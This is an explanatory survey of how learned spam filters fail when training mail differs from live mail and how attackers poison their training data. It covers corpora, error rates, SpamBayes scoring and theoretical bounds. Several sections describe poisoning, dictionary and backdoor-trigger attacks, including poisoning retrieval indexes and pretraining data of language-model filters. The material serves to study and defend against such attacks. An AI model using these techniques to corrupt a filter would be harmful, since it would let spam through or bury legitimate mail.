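# Data poisoning and learned spam filters when training mail differs from live mail

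## How spam filters learn, and the difference between shifted and poisoned training data

A spam filter is a program that sorts incoming email into spam and legitimate mail, which engineers call ham. Early filters used rules that people wrote by hand. Most later filters also learn which features separate ham from spam, using messages that someone has already labelled.

That collection, the training mail, may be old, or it may come from people whose correspondence looks nothing like the live mail, the messages the filter receives once it is in use. This mismatch is called dataset shift. Since anyone can send an email, an outsider may also be able to plant messages in the training mail on purpose, which is data poisoning. Both cause the filter to make mistakes on live mail, so they can look alike from the outside.

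### One message through a filter

Cormack (2008) describes how a spam filter usually works in *Email Spam Filtering*, a survey of the field. Suppose a message arrives with the subject "Your invoice". The filter turns the text into features, such as whether the word "invoice" occurs, or into tokens, which are short, numbered chunks of text. It uses these to compute a score, which is higher for likelier spam. If the score is above a threshold, the message goes to a quarantine folder; otherwise it goes to the inbox. People read the inbox regularly but rarely or never check the quarantine, so an invoice quarantined by mistake may never be read.

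If the user notices the mistake and reports it, the message goes back to the filter with a corrected label. The filter learns from it at once or at the next periodic retraining, and slightly changes the weight it gives the word "invoice".

This feedback keeps a filter current, but some of its labels are wrong even when nobody is attacking. Cormack cites a study in which Hotmail users mislabelled about 3% of a random selection of their own mail. Some filters also pool reports from many users, and a spammer can join and deliberately mislabel messages.

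### What each kind of filter learns from

A classical filter represents each message as a "bag of words", a list of how often each distinct word from the training mail occurs in it, ignoring word order. TF-IDF, a common refinement, gives less weight to words that appear in many messages. A learning method then uses the list to classify the message as spam or ham. Naive Bayes estimates how strongly each word indicates spam and combines the estimates as if words occurred independently. In Cormack's example, "money" occurs in 100 spam messages and 5 ham messages, so the odds that a message containing it is spam are 20 to 1. A support vector machine instead treats each message as a point in a space with one dimension per word, and fits the boundary that leaves the widest gap between ham and spam. With either method, the filter learns about words only from the labelled mail. Adding five more ham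 messages containing "money" to Cormack's example would halve the odds to 10 to 1.

A fine-tuned language-model filter starts with a neural network already trained on general text and trains it further on labelled mail. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, did this with BERT and GPT-2, two models that are small and old by present standards. They added a classification head, a final layer with one output for ham and one for spam, and ran through the training mail twice, adjusting the network's weights to bring its outputs closer to the labels. Unlike a bag-of-words model, such a network uses word order and context, though it may not process the whole message. Tang and Li capped the input at 32 tokens, roughly a subject line and an opening sentence or two. The filter's training data includes both the labelled mail and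 the general text used for pretraining, which the filter's operator usually did not collect and cannot inspect.

A prompted filter needs no labelled mail. The operator gives a large language model a message and asks whether it is spam. *MeAJOR Corpus* (Mendes, Maia and Praça, 2025) describes one such system, ChatSpamDetector, which passes the raw text of an email to GPT-4 to detect phishing. *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), a study of text-message spam, is one of the few to test prompted and fine-tuned versions of models on the same altered messages.

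The term "training data" is less clear for a prompted filter. It still includes the pretraining text, but the operator may also put a few labelled messages into the prompt as examples, or keep a retrieval index, a searchable store from which the system fetches messages similar to the new one and adds them to the prompt. These examples influence the verdict without changing the model's weights, so a person who can write to the index can poison the filter in much the same way as a person who can write to a classical filter's training folder. If the filter uses neither examples nor an index, someone who can only send mail has no data to poison, though they still control the message being classified.

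### The public corpora

Spam is easy to collect because a honeypot, an email address with no legitimate purpose, will gather it unattended. Ham, or legitimate email, is harder to collect because, as Cormack points out, few people will publish their own email and expose everyone who wrote to them. One set of corpora replaced every distinct word with an arbitrary number, which protects the writers but makes the corpora of little use to a filter built on a language model. Mendes and colleagues list the disclosure of personal information among the reasons new collections are still hard to acquire. Organisations without a large mail service therefore rely on public corpora, most of which date from 2000 to 2010.

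The figures below come from Jáñez-Martino, Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *A review of spam email detection*.

| Corpus | Date | Messages | Spam share | Source of the ham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam | 2000 | 2,893 | 16.6% | The Linguist List, an academic mailing list |
| SpamAssassin | 2002–2006 | 6,047 | 31.4% | Public forums and donations from users |
| Enron-Spam | 2006 | 29,694 | 43.0% | Six employees of the energy company Enron |
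| TREC 2007 | April–July 2007 | 75,419 | 66.6% | One mail server with many accounts |
| Bruce Guenter archive, 2010 | 2010 | 649,974 | 100% | None |
| Bruce Guenter archive, 2018 | 2018 | 77,261 | 100% | None |

The Enron-Spam row probably leaves out one folder, which Jáñez-Martino and colleagues removed because it overlapped with SpamAssassin. Tang and Li report 33,092 messages in Enron-Spam, about half of them spam. TREC 2007 comes from a filter competition at the Text Retrieval Conference, and its server also hosted honeypot accounts. Guenter, a private individual, has published the spam from his mailbox every month since 1998.

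Two more collections appear often. CEAS 2008, from another filter competition, has 39,154 messages in the version that Mendes and colleagues list. The SMS Spam Collection has 5,572 text messages, 13.4% of them spam. It contains no email, and its messages are short, informal and full of abbreviations.

In several of these corpora, the ham and the spam come from different places, which is a more serious flaw than the corpora's age. Enron-Spam, for example, combines the mail of Enron employees with spam from four outside sources. A filter can score well on such a corpus by recognising where a message came from. Cormack gives a small example from the related TREC 2005 corpus, which also mixes Enron mail with outside spam. When he ran a learning method over the "To:" lines of 18 messages, it learned a rule that is useless outside Enron, treating "ENRON" in capitals as a sign of ham and "enron"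 in lower case as a sign of spam.

The corpora also share material. Some of the spam in Enron-Spam comes from SpamAssassin and some from the Guenter archive, so training on one corpus and testing on another does not always test a filter on new sources.

Results from the 2005 TREC competition suggest that public corpora are decent for comparing learning methods. The competition ran the same filters on public and private mail and, by Cormack's account, got reasonably consistent results. But each filter learned from the same stream of mail on which it was tested, so the results are no evidence that a filter trained on Enron's mail will work on a hospital's mail.

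### Counting the errors

Take 1,000 messages, 200 of them ham and 800 spam, and a filter that handles them like this:

| | Ham | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered to the inbox | 196 | 40 |
| Sent to quarantine | 4 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of ham that the filter flags as spam, here 4 out of 200, or 2%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of spam that it lets through, here 40 out of 800, or 5%. Accuracy, the share of all messages that the filter gets right, is 95.6%. A filter that quarantined everything would reach 80% accuracy on the same mail, with an FPR of 100%. Because accuracy depends on how much of the test mail is spam, it is useful to have the two error rates separately. A false positive is usually the worse error, since the recipient may never find out about it.

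Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. For one level of filter quality in Cormack's survey, a threshold that misfiles 1% of ham lets through 1% of spam, while one that misfiles only 0.1% of ham lets through 10% of spam. Choosing the threshold to meet a target FPR is called calibration, and it also requires sample mail. If the sample does not resemble the live mail, the actual FPR will differ from the target.

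### Dataset shift

Nearly all of these methods assume that the training mail and the live mail come from the same distribution. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2011), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift as any failure of that assumption. Write x for the features of a message and y for its label. Shift is then the case where

$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{live}}(x, y).$$

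They separate three pure forms, according to which part of the distribution moves.

- **Covariate shift** is a change in the messages, P(x), while the right label for any given message, P(y|x), stays the same. A filter trained on the Linguist List goes to work in a hospital and meets shift rotas and lab results. Nobody has changed their mind about what spam is, but the filter has never seen mail like this.
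- **Prior probability shift** is a change in the share of spam, P(y), while spam and ham each look as they did before. In one user's mail, which Cormack tracked, spam rose from 82% to 95% of the total between 2004 and 2007.
- **Concept shift** is a change in what counts as spam: P(y|x) moves although the messages do not. A user signs up for a shop's newsletter, loses interest, and starts reporting it. The text is the same as last month's and the label is now the opposite.

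The change in spam share can do harm even when a filter's FPR and FNR stay the same. *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of a classifier trained on half spam and then used where only 10% of mail is spam. In such an inbox, the filter from the table above would quarantine 18 of the 900 ham messages and 95 of the 100 spam messages in every 1,000. Ham would then make up 16% of the quarantine folder, up from about 0.5% before the change.

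In real mail, concept drift, meaning shift that develops over time as spam and ham change, usually combines several of these forms. In the Guenter archive, 76% of the spam from 2010 was in English, compared with 18% in 2018. Ham also drifts, for example when a company changes its line of business. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered the combined cases, where the messages and their relation to the labels both change, impossible to solve at the time.

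Shift can also exist from the first day because of how the training mail was gathered. Selecting messages purely at random causes no shift, but the ham in public corpora is what somebody was willing or forced to publish. A standard repair is to give more weight to training messages of the kinds that are common in live mail. Moreno-Torres and colleagues note that this works poorly when a kind of message had no chance of being selected. For example, if no hospital has ever released its mail, the training set contains no hospital mail to give more weight to.

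### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

In data poisoning, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025), an adversary controls part of the training data and inserts or modifies examples. The poisoning rate is the share of training messages that the adversary controls. In evasion, the attacker alters a message so that an already trained filter misclassifies it, for example by writing "fr3e" for "free", but doesn't change the training data.

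A backdoor attack requires access to both the training mail and the live mail. The attacker plants training messages that contain a trigger, such as a rare word, and are labeled ham, then puts the same trigger into the spam they want to get through. The filter can still classify mail without the trigger normally, which makes the backdoor hard to notice. Researchers measure the attack's success by the label flip rate, the share of spam containing the trigger that the filter classifies as ham.

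How much an attacker can do depends a good deal on who sets the labels. Someone who only sends email controls the text but not the label, which the recipient or the filter assigns. NIST calls poisoning under this restriction "clean-label". Experiments that also let the attacker choose the labels assume more access, such as to the training files or a reporting scheme.

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, sort attacks by three questions. Does the attacker influence training (a "causative" attack) or only the messages that a finished filter receives ("exploratory")? Is the aim to get spam through (an attack on "integrity") or to disrupt ordinary mail, usually by getting ham blocked (on "availability")? And is the attack targeted at a particular message or indiscriminate? That makes eight classes. Their spam examples for the first two questions are these:

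| | Spam gets through | Ordinary mail suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker influences training | Send harmless-looking mail that shares its words with a coming spam campaign | Send spam padded with ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block normal mail |
| Attacker influences only live messages | Disguise the wording of the spam | Flood an inbox with unwanted mail |

Barreno and colleagues illustrate the top left cell, the least intuitive one, with a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends the innocent "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that checks only which words occur cannot distinguish the two messages. If it learns the first one as ham before the campaign begins, it may let the sales pitch into the inbox. The attack is targeted if the spammer has one fixed pitch to get through, and indiscriminate if any of a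 large number of variants would do.

The top right cell shows that one message can both evade a filter and poison its training data. Spam padded with ordinary words may slip past the current filter. If the recipient then reports it as spam, the filter learns to associate those words with spam and becomes more likely to misclassify ham that contains them, even though the message was labeled correctly.

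### Shift needs no attacker

Unlike poisoning, dataset shift can happen without anyone intending it. The two are easy to confuse because spammers also cause shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe adversaries who keep changing the live mail to evade what a filter has learned, which makes it differ from the training mail without any tampering with the training data.

When a filter trained on one corpus does badly on another, the result measures the damage from unintended differences between the two. It does not show how much damage an attacker could do by choosing the training messages carefully, or how many messages that would take. The natural remedy for shift, retraining often on recent live mail, also gives an attacker who writes some of that mail a way to poison the filter.

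Researchers do not always distinguish between these terms. Tang and Li use "data poisoning" for an ordinary test across corpora, in which nobody tampered with the training data. Jáñez-Martino and colleagues use "poisoning text" for innocent words that spammers add to a message to get it past a filter, which is evasion unless the filter later trains on those messages.

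## Formal analyses of how a gap in the training mail helps an attacker

An old corpus holds little evidence about words that were rare when its messages were written, even if they are common in live mail today. Anyone who can add training messages can supply the missing evidence. The effect is easiest to calculate for SpamBayes, an open-source classical filter from the early 2000s that scores each word separately.

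### How SpamBayes scores a word

Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem* (2003), gave the formula behind the score. For a word w, let b(w) be the share of spam training messages that contain it, and g(w) the share of ham training messages that do. The raw score is

$$p(w) = \frac{b(w)}{b(w) + g(w)}.$$

The score runs from 0, for a word that occurs only in ham, to 1, for a word that occurs only in spam. Because b and g are shares, the score does not depend on how much of the training mail is spam. Robinson wanted the filter to judge a message on its own characteristics, whether the user receives 10% spam or 90%.

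The raw score is overconfident about rare words. A word that occurs in one spam message and nowhere else gets a score of 1, on the evidence of a single email. Robinson therefore pulls the score towards a neutral value:

$$f(w) = \frac{s\,x + n\,p(w)}{s + n}.$$

In this formula, n is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the score given to a word that appears in none of them, and s is the weight of x. He suggests x = 0.5 and s = 1, so x counts for as much as one message. SpamBayes gave x less weight, with a default s of 0.45, according to a post to the project's mailing list, *SpamBayes now filers less than 50% of my spam* (Pitt, 2003).

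The next table uses numbers invented for illustration. The training mail is 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, with s = 1. The attacker adds 100 spam messages that contain both words, for a poisoning rate of about 1%.

| | Word common in the corpus | Word rare in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Ham messages containing it | 500 | 2 |
| Spam messages containing it | 50 | 0 |
| Score before the attack | 0.09 | 0.17 |
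| Score after 100 attack messages | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| Attack messages needed to reach 0.5 | 500 | 2 |

Suppose the rare word is "zoom", and one in ten live ham messages now contains it. About 500 of 5,000 recent ham messages would contain the word, and if the corpus had a similar number of spam messages, the same attack would leave the word's spam score near 0.23. With the old corpus, the score ends up at 0.98. Poisoning has the most effect on words with few examples in the training corpus, and smoothing hardly helps because it has the weight of only one message.

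A single word seldom decides how SpamBayes classifies a message, because the filter combines the scores of the message's most significant words to label it "ham", "spam" or "unsure". But an attacker can target many words at once. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) observed that adding a word to an attack message does not change the scores of other words in SpamBayes. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail therefore does best to include every word the victim might receive, which is the idea behind the dictionary attack. The attacker doesn't need to know which words are rare or missing in the training mail, but their scores change the most.

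Old mail can also harm a filter without an attacker. Pitt pointed out that a word looks more like spam if the operator adds ham that lacks it. Suppose a word occurs in 50 of 1,000 recent ham messages and 10 of 1,000 recent spam messages, for a raw spam score of 0.17. If the operator adds 4,000 old ham messages that never use the word, the share of ham containing it falls from 5% to 1% and its score rises to 0.5.

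### A bound on live error

SpamBayes is one filter with an unusually simple formula. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a result that covers a much wider range of classifiers, and one of their own examples is a spam filter that moves from a group of existing users to a new one. For any filter h that the learning method could produce,

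$$\varepsilon_{\text{live}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \lambda.$$

The left side is the filter's error rate on live mail. On the right, ε_train is its error rate on mail from the same source as the training mail. (When the operator estimates d from a finite sample, there is a further term that shrinks as the sample grows.)

The distance d measures how different training mail and live mail look to this type of filter. Any two filters that the method could produce disagree on some fraction of training mail and some fraction of live mail, and half of d is the largest gap between those fractions over all such pairs. Computing d requires no spam labels, so an operator can estimate it by training a classifier to tell training mail from live mail. The better that classifier does, the larger the distance. If it misjudges only 5% of each kind, half of d is at least about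 0.9, and the bound is nearly useless because no error rate can exceed 1. Enron mail, full of dates and names from around 2001, is probably about that easy to recognise.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single filter can achieve on training and live mail. It is small if people agree about what spam is, but large under concept shift, because no filter can match two contradictory sets of labels. Measuring λ requires labels for live mail.

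None of the three terms accounts for an attacker. The proof assumes that both sets of mail are drawn at random from fixed distributions, but an attacker who studies the filter and writes training messages to mislead it does not choose them at random. The operator also can no longer measure ε_train directly, because errors counted on contaminated mail include errors on planted messages as well as on honestly labelled ones.

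A lemma from the proof is more useful here than the theorem. The rate at which two filters disagree can change by at most half of d between old mail and live mail. Suppose a clean filter and its poisoned version disagree on 1% of old mail. If d is small, they disagree on little more than 1% of live mail, and a test on held-back corpus messages measures the damage fairly well. If d is large, they may disagree on most live mail while the test shows almost no damage. For example, "Zoom" in the table occurs in 2 of 5,000 old ham messages, so its new score would barely affect the results of a test on old ham.

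*Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to directly linking shift and poisoning. It studies methods that use labelled old data and unlabelled live data to find features on which the two look alike. Its theorem gives a lower bound on the live error, complementing the upper bound above. The live error is at least the mismatch between the old and live labelling rules, as seen through the chosen features, minus both the training error and the distance between the old and live data on those features. A method can therefore reduce the training error and the distance to zero and still have a high live error if the mismatch is large.

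In one of their constructed examples, two sets of features look equally good on all the data the learner can see, but one gives low error on live data and the other gives high error. A little false information about the live labels is enough to change which set the learner picks. When they poisoned 10% of the labelled data in image-recognition tasks, accuracy on the live images fell to almost zero in some cases. They contrast this with the small loss of overall accuracy that poisoning usually causes when training and test data match. This is decent evidence that shift can magnify poisoning, though 10% is a large share of the data to poison. The methods they broke are also built to align two data sets, which an ordinary spam filter never tries to do.

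*Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) covers shift and poisoning in one theorem, for models that learn to combine k relevant bits step by step. In that setting, any shift makes training worse, and flipping a fraction 1/(2(k − 1)) of the intermediate values, about 3% for k = 16, makes it fail. The task is too artificial for that number to apply to email.

### From an old corpus to poisoned training data

The argument that shift enables poisoning assumes that an old corpus forces the operator to retrain on live mail, some of which outsiders write. Nelson and colleagues call the attacker's access to the training mail the contamination assumption, and it holds for several ways of running a filter. If the operator retrains on all mail, the attacker's messages enter the training set automatically. If people label the mail by hand, the messages still enter, correctly labeled as spam. If the filter learns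 only from its mistakes, the attacker can try to write messages that the current filter misclassifies.

Ben-David and colleagues also analysed training on a mixture, with weight α on live mail and 1 − α on old mail. The weighted error differs from the live error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ), so a larger gap is a reason to put more weight on live mail, but doing so also gives more weight to any planted messages in it. Suppose there are 10,000 old messages and 500 live ones, and an attacker planted 25 of the live ones. If every message counts equally, the planted ones carry 0.24% of the weight. If the live mail gets half the total weight, they carry 2.5%, about ten times as much, without the attacker sending anything more. The other 475 live messages gain by the same factor, however, and they supply the kinds of mail that the old corpus lacks.

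An operator doesn't have to retrain a filter. If it is trained only once, outsiders have nothing to poison unless somebody tampered with the corpus beforehand, but the difference between training mail and live mail remains and usually grows. According to SpamBayes' *Background Reading*, the filter finds little evidence either way in a message unlike anything in its training mail and gives it a score near 0.5, meaning "unsure". Nelson and colleagues consider ham marked "unsure" nearly as bad as ham marked "spam", since the user must either search another folder or sort the mail by hand. A filter that is never retrained is also easier to evade, because wording that gets through once will keep getting through.

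Robinson's formula ignores the order in which messages arrive, so it does not support the further premise that an uncovered region takes its label from whoever fills it first. A word missing from the corpus scores 0.5. One attack message containing the word raises its score to 0.75, and a hundred raise it above 0.99. If a tenth of live ham contains the word, adding 1,000 correctly labeled ham messages lowers the score to 0.54.

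Poisoning a word early helps an attacker because, until it is corrected, the filter quarantines some legitimate mail containing that word, and mistakes in quarantine tend to go unreported. If the filter then retrains on its own verdicts, it counts the quarantined mail as more spam containing the word, which reinforces the error. The early lead therefore helps against a filter that learns from its own output, but much less against one whose users correct it promptly.

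The argument also assumes that sanitisation, the removal of suspicious examples before training, fails. It may fail because a rule tuned on old mail can't tell new kinds of honest mail from an attack. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) proves that no poisoned item is exchangeable with clean data, meaning, roughly, that it can never pass as one more ordinary draw from the same source. The practical test based on this result needs some clean data for comparison, and how little would be enough is an open question. But an honest message about a video call is not exchangeable with mail from 2001 either, so a detector with only old mail for comparison could flag both. An operator with even a modest sample of trusted recent mail is in a much better position.

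Sanitisation can also judge a message by its effect instead of its novelty. Nelson and colleagues tried rejecting any message that made the filter noticeably worse on a sample of labelled mail. The rule could not detect attacks aimed at one particular future email, because the harm did not show up in the sample. For the same reason, a rule tested on a sample of old mail would probably miss damage confined to new vocabulary.

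### Certified limits on the damage

If a filter survives every known attack, a better attack may still exist. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, instead calculated a ceiling on the harm from any attack of a given size. In their set-up the attacker knows all n clean training examples and the learning method, and adds εn examples of their own. The defender discards everything outside a "feasible set" F, for instance messages too far from the average of their class, and trains a linear classifier on the rest. The ceiling is

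$$\min_{\theta}\left[\frac{1}{n}L(\theta; D_c) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta; x, y)\right].$$

θ stands for the classifier's weights, D_c for the clean data, and ℓ for the loss, a penalty that grows with how wrong the classifier is about an example. L is the sum of those penalties over the clean data. The second part of the formula is the largest penalty for any example in F, multiplied by the amount of poison. If some classifier does well on the clean data and is not badly wrong about anything in F, the attacker can do little damage.

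The certificate assumes that loss on test data is close to loss on the clean training data, and that removing outliers does the clean data little harm. Dataset shift breaks the first assumption, so an operator could hold an excellent certificate for an old corpus and still have no guarantee for live mail. Combining the certificate with Ben-David and colleagues' result partly repairs this, because for the loss in question the certified ceiling also limits the error rate on mail from the old source. The live error is then at most roughly the ceiling plus ½d + λ.

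Steinhardt and colleagues also compared ways of choosing F. When the defender knew the true class averages, no attack they tried on a set of handwritten 1s and 7s pushed the error above 4%, even with 30% poison, and the certified limit was 7%. When the defender calculated the averages from the poisoned data, the attack shifted them and the error reached 40%, though the data set was still safe at 5% poison or less. A mail operator who fixes the averages using old mail will discard legitimate new messages, but updating them from live mail lets the attacker's messages shift them too.

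Their Enron data had 4,137 emails and 5,166 distinct words, and a classifier trained on clean data got 97% of test messages right. The Enron data was still much easier to attack than the image sets, even when the defender knew the true averages. It is uncertain how much easier, because the certified upper bound on the damage was far above the damage from the best attack they found. They attribute a similar result on film reviews to the large number of irrelevant words, which let an attacker poison the data without looking like an outlier. Because the calculation needs clean data, they recommend the method for designing defences, not as a guarantee for a running system.

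### Why some data resists poisoning

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, asked why the same attacks ruin some data sets and barely touch others. They ran the strongest known attacks on linear classifiers, with poison equal to 3% of the clean data and no sanitisation. These are their results for support vector machines:

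| Data set | Error before | Error after | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ attacker's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 1.2% | 3.6% | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 24.7% | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 0.8% | 8.7% | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 4.3% | 10.9% | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 34.8% | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline messages | 0.2% | 33.3% | 1.18 | 0.01 |

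The last two columns describe the data along the direction the clean classifier uses to tell the classes apart. Separation is the distance between the class averages, and spread is the standard deviation within the classes. The attacker's range is the distance between the most extreme examples the attacker may insert. Data is harder to poison when the classes are far apart and compact and the attacker's range is small. For one-dimensional data with bell-shaped classes, Suya and colleagues work out the best possible attack exactly. For general data, they prove an upper limit on the damage, much like the one Steinhardt's team used, that rises as the attacker's range widens.

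Enron does badly on both measures. The last row shows that high accuracy does not make a filter safe. Removing the 3% of messages nearest the classifier's boundary cut the clean error to 0.2%, but poisoning still raised it to 33.3%. Sanitisation helped a little by narrowing the attacker's range, which raised the last ratio from 0.01 to 0.11. With sanitisation, poisoning increased the error from 3.2% to 28.8%. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) reached 24% error on Enron with attacks designed to evade a range of sanitisation methods.

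These attackers choose the labels as well as the text, whereas Nelson and colleagues assume that every attack message enters training labeled as spam. The attackers also know the clean training data. That assumption usually seems to give an attacker too much knowledge, but it holds for a filter trained on a public corpus such as Enron-Spam, which anyone can download.

The training and test mail in the Enron experiments came from the same corpus, so the results show that the corpus is vulnerable to poisoning even without a gap. They don't measure how much more vulnerable a gap would make it. The theory suggests that a gap would make poisoning more damaging, because words from outside the corpus could widen the attacker's range, and classes that are well separated in old mail may overlap in live mail. Neither team tested this, and Suya and colleagues stress that their experiments show only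 a correlation between the ratios and the damage.

They also discuss the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which other researchers proposed and which applies to any learning method and to attacks on a particular test example. Under the conjecture, a training set of size N can tolerate around N/n poisoned examples, where n is the number of clean examples the most efficient learner would need to get the test example right. For a kind of email that takes 100 examples to learn, a training set of 10,000 messages could tolerate something like 100 poisoned ones. If the kind is so rare in the corpus that a learner needs 2,000 random messages to pick it up, the training set could tolerate only about five. The constant is unknown, so only the comparison between these figures is meaningful. Like the word-score example, it suggests that a corpus is weakest on the kinds of mail it rarely contains.

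### What pretraining changes

A language-model filter starts with some information about far more words than any mail corpus contains. It already represents "Zoom" as similar to "meeting" and "call" before it sees any labelled mail, so two ham messages about meetings may influence it more than they would influence SpamBayes.

A small experiment on images by Suya and colleagues suggests the same. They trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from neural networks of varying quality, and poisoned only the classifiers' training data. Better features moved the classes further apart relative to both their spread and the attacker's range. As these two ratios rose, the damage from poisoning fell, with a correlation of −0.98 for each. The results were similar when the networks' pretraining data contained no trucks or ships, which is closer to the case of a filter receiving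 new kinds of mail. The theory behind the experiment covers only linear classifiers on fixed features, so it does not apply when fine-tuning changes the features too, as it usually does.

The experiment also assumed clean pretraining data. The owner of a real filter doesn't control that data, and much of it comes from the open web, where outsiders can publish pages as easily as they can send email. The contamination assumption therefore applies to pretraining too, even for a prompted filter that never retrains. An attacker may also tamper with a model's weights before the owner downloads them. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models pretraining data as a stream of independent examples, each poisoned with a fixed probability. One version of its poison stays below the thresholds at which the learner cuts off extreme values, so the cut-off doesn't affect it.

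## Tests of classical filters on mail from other sources and other years

The theory in the previous section gives bounds on how badly a filter can do on unfamiliar mail, but they are too loose to predict how well it will do in practice. The simplest way to find out is to train a filter on one public corpus and test it on another, as Jáñez-Martino and colleagues did with twenty filters.

### Five corpora against one another

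The tests used the Ling-Spam, SpamAssassin, Enron-Spam, TREC 2007 and CSDMC corpora. CSDMC comes from a 2010 data-mining competition and contains 4,327 messages, 32% of them spam. Four filters were trained on each corpus: naive Bayes and a support vector machine, each with plain word counts and with TF-IDF. Each filter had a vocabulary of 9,000 words.

They first measured each filter on its own corpus by tenfold cross-validation. This means splitting the corpus into ten parts, training on nine, testing on the tenth, and repeating until every part has served as the test. By this measure all twenty filters had an accuracy above 95% and an FPR below 4%. Then they ran each filter on the other four corpora. These are the results for naive Bayes with TF-IDF, with the error rate first and the FPR second, both in percent:

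| Tested on | Trained on Ling-Spam | Trained on SpamAssassin | Trained on Enron-Spam | Trained on TREC 2007 | Trained on CSDMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam | **0.9 / 0.0** | 13.5 / 13.8 | 8.0 / 9.0 | 6.0 / 6.0 | 48.8 / 56.4 |
| SpamAssassin | 25.5 / 30.8 | **2.6 / 1.0** | 35.7 / 46.8 | 15.9 / 17.1 | 6.1 / 4.3 |
| Enron-Spam | 18.2 / 11.5 | 24.4 / 18.4 | **2.5 / 1.5** | 16.5 / 23.7 | 27.8 / 28.3 |
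| TREC 2007 | 24.6 / 20.8 | 24.1 / 6.7 | 18.3 / 34.1 | **3.4 / 1.4** | 22.6 / 20.2 |
| CSDMC | 25.2 / 27.1 | 11.2 / 0.5 | 29.2 / 39.7 | 14.3 / 9.3 | **4.5 / 3.0** |

Filters trained and tested on the same corpus (in bold) had error rates of 1% to 5%. Testing them on a different corpus gave error rates from 6.0% to 48.8%, with a median of about 20%. In 14 of these 20 cross-corpus pairings, the filter marked more than 10% of legitimate mail as spam.

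The other three combinations had even worse failures. Naive Bayes with plain word counts, trained on CSDMC, misclassified 66.9% of Ling-Spam, while calling every message ham would misclassify only 16.6%. The same method trained on Ling-Spam flagged 86.8% of CSDMC's ham as spam, the highest false positive rate of all.

Scores within a corpus were also a poor guide to choosing a method. With TF-IDF, the support vector machine beat naive Bayes on every corpus in cross-validation. On TREC 2007 it got 99.4% right, against 96.7% for naive Bayes. But when both filters trained on TREC 2007 were tested on the other four corpora, the support vector machine scored 9 to 57 percentage points lower than naive Bayes on each. Jáñez-Martino and colleagues suspect that it performs poorly with so many features.

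Any one of these failures is hard to explain because the corpora differ in several ways at once. CSDMC and Ling-Spam are ten years apart, come from different sources, contain different proportions of spam, and were labeled by different people. Ling-Spam's ham also includes job postings and software announcements, which a filter trained on other mail may mistake for advertising. The 48.8% error combines the effects of all these differences, which the experiment cannot separate.

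Source may matter more than date. SpamAssassin and CSDMC both come largely from public forums, and filters trained on one and tested on the other had errors of only 1.4% to 11.2% across all four combinations, even though CSDMC is several years younger. Messages shared between the two datasets would also produce low errors. Enron-Spam and TREC 2007 appeared a year apart but have different sources, and errors between them were 14.8% to 43.1%.

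Nobody was trying to mislead these filters during training, so the results measure unintended shift alone.

### Catching spam from 2010 and 2018

Jáñez-Martino and colleagues also ran the twenty filters on English spam from the Guenter archive. Filters trained on Enron-Spam caught 89% to 91% of the spam from 2010 and 81% to 91% of the spam from 2018. Most of those trained on SpamAssassin or Ling-Spam caught far less, and some caught only about half.

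According to the paper, Enron-Spam includes 2004 and 2005 spam from the Guenter archive, so these filters had already learned from spam sent to the same collector. The results therefore don't show that Enron-Spam is still good training data.

Another explanation is that the filters tend to classify unfamiliar mail as spam. The archive contains no ham, so a filter that flagged every message would score 100%. The support vector machine trained on TREC 2007 with TF-IDF had the best result on the 2018 spam, 97.2%, but it also flagged 27% to 74% of the ham in the other four corpora. The Enron-trained filters also flagged a lot of unfamiliar ham. The test also left out spam in other languages, and the growth of that spam was probably the archive's largest change since 2010.

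### Old mail from the same inbox

Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, kept the recipient the same to measure the effect of the mail's age. They used the private mail of two people. One mailbox, from an English-speaking country, had received 160,000 messages in eight months, 95% of them spam. The other, from a French-speaking country, held about 207,000 messages from eleven months and had much more ham, including many newsletters.

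Their filter used logistic regression, which learns a weight for each feature and converts the weighted sum into a probability. The features were four-character sequences from the start of each message, headers included. They always tested the filter on the latest month of mail and trained it on a single earlier month, going further back each time. Their main measure was the chance that the filter gives a random ham message a higher spam score than a random spam message.

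In the first mailbox, that chance was 0.02% with training mail from the month before, and 0.1% to 0.2% with mail six or seven months old. In the second mailbox, it rose from about 0.015% to 0.025% over ten months, a change smaller than the margin of error. Actual misclassifications were also rare. In one of the worse runs on the second mailbox, the filter flagged 60 of 5,395 ham messages, or 1.1%, and 26 of those were newsletters from news outlets, which were unlike the rest of that person's mail.

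Several months of ageing did much less harm than a change of corpus. This is decent evidence that drift within one inbox can be slow, but it covers only two people, one type of filter and less than a year. Martins da Cruz and Cormack expect that naive Bayes might behave differently.

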